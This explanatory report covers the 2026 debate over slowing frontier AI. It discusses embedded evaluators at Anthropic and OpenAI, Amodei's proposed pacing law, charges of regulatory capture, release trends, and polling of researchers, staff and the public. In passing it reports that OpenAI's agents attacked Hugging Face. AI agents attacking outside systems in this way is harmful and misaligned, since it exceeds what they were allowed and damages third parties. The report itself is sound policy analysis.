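Anthropic soon kept its September promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

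Karpf had doubted that this would work. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He also expects the evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the company, since they earn far less than its engineers. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

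METR's assessment of Anthropic partly answers him. It gave outsiders an estimate they could not have made themselves of how fast the company is improving its models. But Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence and had already announced the main finding, that AI is speeding up AI research. The arrangement will face a harder test when evaluators find something the company would prefer to hide.

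### A waiting period and a late start

On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become mandatory. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined process meant to avoid what Amodei called "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

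The other two principles concern speed. One is the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, but still allow ordinary uses such as writing code to filter data. The other principle is to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

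Anthropic itself began a trial of a 14-day wait for research that expands AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company will use the six weeks or more to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Lifland expects these steps to delay dangerous capabilities by a few days to a few weeks.

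These steps are small, but they affect development itself, unlike the restrictions on Mythos Preview. Anthropic took them eleven days after its shares began trading, when new investors had reason to want it to move quickly. But it waits at most a quarter as long as it thinks the law should require. This is consistent with its position in February that a company acting alone can exercise only a little restraint. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

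### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a company shapes rules to suit itself instead of the public. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. In June, Axios had expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

Some of Anthropic's proposals would hardly hurt its own business. It already tests its models and has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring both would mainly burden companies that don't. Limiting the pace of development for all companies would also tend to preserve their current ranking, in which Anthropic is ahead. In September, Amodei recommended coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

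Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. A rule that keeps new models out of research hurts the company with the strongest model most, and the legal wait would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's trial. Amodei also opposes two things that companies often want from a federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

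The charge of regulatory capture is therefore plausible for some of the rules and weak for others. It also doesn't settle whether the rules would make AI safer. A leading company is more likely to accept a limit that preserves its lead, so almost any agreement that includes the leader will look somewhat self-serving.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The best evidence for this prediction is that Anthropic dropped the promise in February.

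He would rather have public authorities decide, and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it requires a government that wants to act. The Trump administration prefers self-policing, although it showed in June that it is willing to intervene forcefully.

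Other critics object to slowing down no matter who sets the limit. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) appeared in TIME two weeks after Amodei's first essay. A common objection is that China would catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees and supports three bills that Amodei wants passed for this purpose.

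### The charge that Anthropic is making the race worse

Critics who want a much slower pace find Anthropic's steps too weak. Lifland thinks Amodei wrongly implies that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. He thinks the slowdown would need to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. He favours an immediate pause, which would also show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

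Others object to Anthropic's whole strategy. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to be the first to build it. The organisers also cited the removal of the pause commitment. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

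Amodei's November essay, published twelve days after the statement, defends the strategy. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. When a few do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

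The spread of embedded evaluators is some evidence for his theory. Anthropic promised them in September, the accord called for outside evaluators two weeks later, and OpenAI announced its own in November. But OpenAI also had a separate reason to accept scrutiny, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, and says the strategy works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason not to lead, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", and says the company sometimes, but not always, makes sacrifices to do the right thing.

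The disagreement depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. The company trained its first Claude model in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. This suggests that one company's restraint doesn't stop the others, which Anthropic can cite in its defence. But Anthropic has since become the leader, so its restraint might matter more now.

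### Whether AI development slowed

Releases did not visibly slow after Amodei's September essay. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis described as an accelerating pace in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version in mid-November. Both companies' best models still ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

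The models also got much better over the year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and Astra 70.3% on the standard version. Astra solved everything when the testers adapted the setup to OpenAI's models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, models had reached 94% by September, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026).

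These scores can't show whether progress changed in September. The two ARC-AGI-3 results are eight months apart, with the essay in between, and a model that already scores 94% has little room to improve. METR's work at Anthropic is more informative because it covers unreleased models. In October, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so any slowdown there was not yet visible.

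As in 2023, release dates also lag behind decisions to slow down. Companies had probably begun work on most of the autumn's models before Amodei called for a slower pace, and Anthropic delayed its next training run only at the end of November. The first model affected by this delay will appear in 2027. Even then, the effect may be too small to detect, because METR's estimates of the recent speed-up vary too widely to reveal a delay of a few days or weeks.

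The 2023 letter was a public appeal with no enforcement and no agreement among rivals, and it did not stop companies from training stronger models. Its failure is poor evidence about what a binding rule would do. Every restriction since then has applied to particular models or to a single company, and no group of frontier companies has tried to slow down together. So nobody has observed whether rivals would keep to a common limit, whether Chinese developers would use it to catch up, or whether safety researchers would use the time well. Testing this would require several companies to keep the same waiting period for a year or more, with evaluators inside each company to confirm that it did.

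## Surveys of researchers, AI company staff and the public

A shared limit on AI development would need the cooperation of the people who build AI and the consent of the public. In polls, most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities support safety rules even if the rules slow development. Americans agree much less about stopping development or risking their country's lead over China. AI researchers were evenly divided in 2023 over whether progress should be faster or slower.

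### AI researchers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. One question was what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

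| Preferred speed | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Only about a third of the researchers chose "slower". In the question, rivals would slow down too, so even researchers who feared that a careless rival would take the lead could choose it.

Many of the same researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The share ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the survey worded the question.

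These answers are three years old, and someone who was content with the speed of AI development in 2023 may now find it too fast, especially if METR is right that one leading company has roughly doubled its pace. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in late 2024. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But in both groups, just under six in ten worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

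### Company staff

The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 chose to do so, and nobody recorded what their colleagues thought, so the signatures can't show what share of AI company staff supported its request. If, for example, 20,000 people could have signed, the signatures would show only that at least 6.9% supported it. The rest could include opponents, people who agreed but didn't want to say so publicly, and people who never saw the statement.

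The signers probably meant what they signed, because they attached their names and employers to a position that could annoy their managers or investors. An anonymous poll can't provide this kind of evidence. The risk of signing varied between companies. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, some staff may have found it easier to sign than to explain why they hadn't.

The signers also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. To find out how many employees share Gao's view, a pollster would have to randomly sample staff at every frontier company, promise them anonymity and ask about a specific delay, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

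### The American public

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and 27% at about the right pace (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", but 54% of Republicans also did.

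The share who think AI is moving too fast was almost the same before the attack on Hugging Face in July. In February, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). The attack and the executives' calls for a slowdown didn't visibly increase the share who think AI is moving too fast, though they may have made people more worried.

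Other polls give somewhat different figures. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters held that view. The size of the majority is therefore uncertain, but only a small minority want faster development in every poll that reports their number.

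People who say AI is developing "too fast" may have very different worries. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. A pause in training stronger models would do little for workers whose employers are already replacing staff with existing models.

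### How wording changes the answer

Support for a pause depends heavily on whether the pollster also offers a milder option. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) asked about an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, while Quinnipiac gave people four options.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you support an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe? (October 2025) | Just under two thirds in favour |
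| Which of four options is closest to your view of what US companies should do? (September 2026) | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

Many people who would say yes to a pause apparently prefer a slowdown if offered one. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month as Quinnipiac's poll, also says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The result from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, is accurate only for the question it asked. A politician who took it as a mandate for a complete halt could lose more than half of those supporters to a proposal to slow development.

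Safety rules are more popular than a halt, even when respondents are told that the rules could slow AI development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9% opposed them. Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports slightly less support, 76% of 2,000 adults, for making companies prove that their systems are safe before release. That question didn't mention slower development, but proving safety is a stricter requirement than meeting a standard.

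Mentioning China has a less predictable effect. Fox News asked registered voters about speed in two ways:

| Question | For caution | Content with the pace | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use of AI in the United States moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Should development be careful, to manage risks, or rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China? | 80% | Not offered | 20% |

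The first row comes from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* and the second from Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). Support for speed more than tripled when the question mentioned China, but support for caution also rose, because the question had no middle option for voters who were content with the current pace. The lack of a middle option probably also helps explain the result in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), where 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly and accept mistakes.

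A cleaner test is to ask the same people the same question twice. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, did this in an older survey. At first, about 19% of voters preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, this rose to 33%, but half still wanted limits.

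People give more divided answers when pollsters say that slowing down could mean falling behind. In a September 2026 Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Change Research had asked 2,702 registered voters in April about stricter rules rather than a slowdown, and a majority wanted the rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

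Most Americans also want their country to stay ahead in AI. A majority in Change Research's March 2025 survey supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress, and RAND reported a similar result in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Wanting both safety rules and a lead is inconsistent only if the rules would eliminate the lead.

Slowing AI development even if China does not is a different proposal from slowing it if China does too, with inspectors to check. Someone could reasonably reject the first and support the second if the situation is a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating but each does badly by cooperating alone. Polling people on both proposals would be far more useful to negotiators than asking again whether AI is moving too fast.

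### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polled people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than the country as a whole. The question was about everyday products, so the answers don't show whether Chinese people would oppose limits on superintelligence. But the result gives some reason to doubt that public pressure would push China's government towards restraint.

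British opinion is closer to American opinion. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw AI smarter than humans.

### Facts, forecasts or values

Polls record what people want, but they seldom reveal the reasoning behind it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for that reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. They used AI models to analyse the episodes from 2018 to March 2026:

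1. The models summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and broke them into conclusions and supporting premises. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of them with four to seven premises.
2. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. They also added premises that a guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. They paired optimistic conclusions on a topic with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could consistently hold both.
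4. If not, they identified the claims that conflicted and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled the roots.

Two models did each step independently, and a third compared their answers and decided. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and thinks that good AI systems would counter bad ones, as spam filters counter spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. Their underlying disagreements are mostly about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover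 from a failure.

The other guests disagreed in similar ways. The table compares what they talked about with what they disagreed about. A small remainder in each column concerns definitions.

| Type of premise | Share of premises about existential risk | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share of root disagreements about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 48% |
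| Current facts | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 7% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concern causes and forecasts. Values matter much more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagree about what counts as a real relationship.

These results support David Manheim's impression that the 2023 debate about a pause was mostly about predictions. However, Koçak and colleagues studied whether people think AI is dangerous, and people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how long to wait. Bostrom's waiting times, for example, depended heavily on whether future people counted. Values therefore probably account for more than 11% of the dispute about speed. One host also chose the guests, and members of the public may disagree for other reasons.

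Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months, yet their views hardly converged. That project also traced the experts' differences mainly to causes and forecasts, which should be easier to resolve with evidence than differences in values. But some forecasts can't be tested in time to be useful, since the clearest proof that superintelligence is uncontrollable would be a catastrophe.

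### From public support to policy

Polls are good evidence that moderate restraint of AI development would be legitimate in the United States, because most voters in both parties say they want the government to require safety standards. Polls are weaker evidence that a complete halt would be legitimate, and weaker still if the halt would let China take the lead.

Popular support doesn't guarantee that politicians will act. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4% of voters named AI as one of the two most important issues facing the country, compared with 8% for crime. A member of Congress could therefore ignore majority opinion on AI and lose few votes, while AI companies have a strong reason to lobby because they have billions of dollars at stake. Voters' priorities could change quickly if AI caused a disaster or many more people lost their jobs to it.

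Voters also don't agree on whom to trust with the decision. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the companies to police themselves. But many people don't trust the government either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well, and Fox News found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. The Future of Life Institute's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI develops, though none of these can currently order a frontier company to slow down.

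Häggström wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody launches a superintelligence. US adults make up only about 3% of that population, so their agreement can't count as everyone else's consent.

A worldwide majority could be wrong about whether slowing AI development would make people safer. Most respondents can't know how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, and the researchers who know most about AI disagree. People can still vote on who may take a risk on others' behalf.
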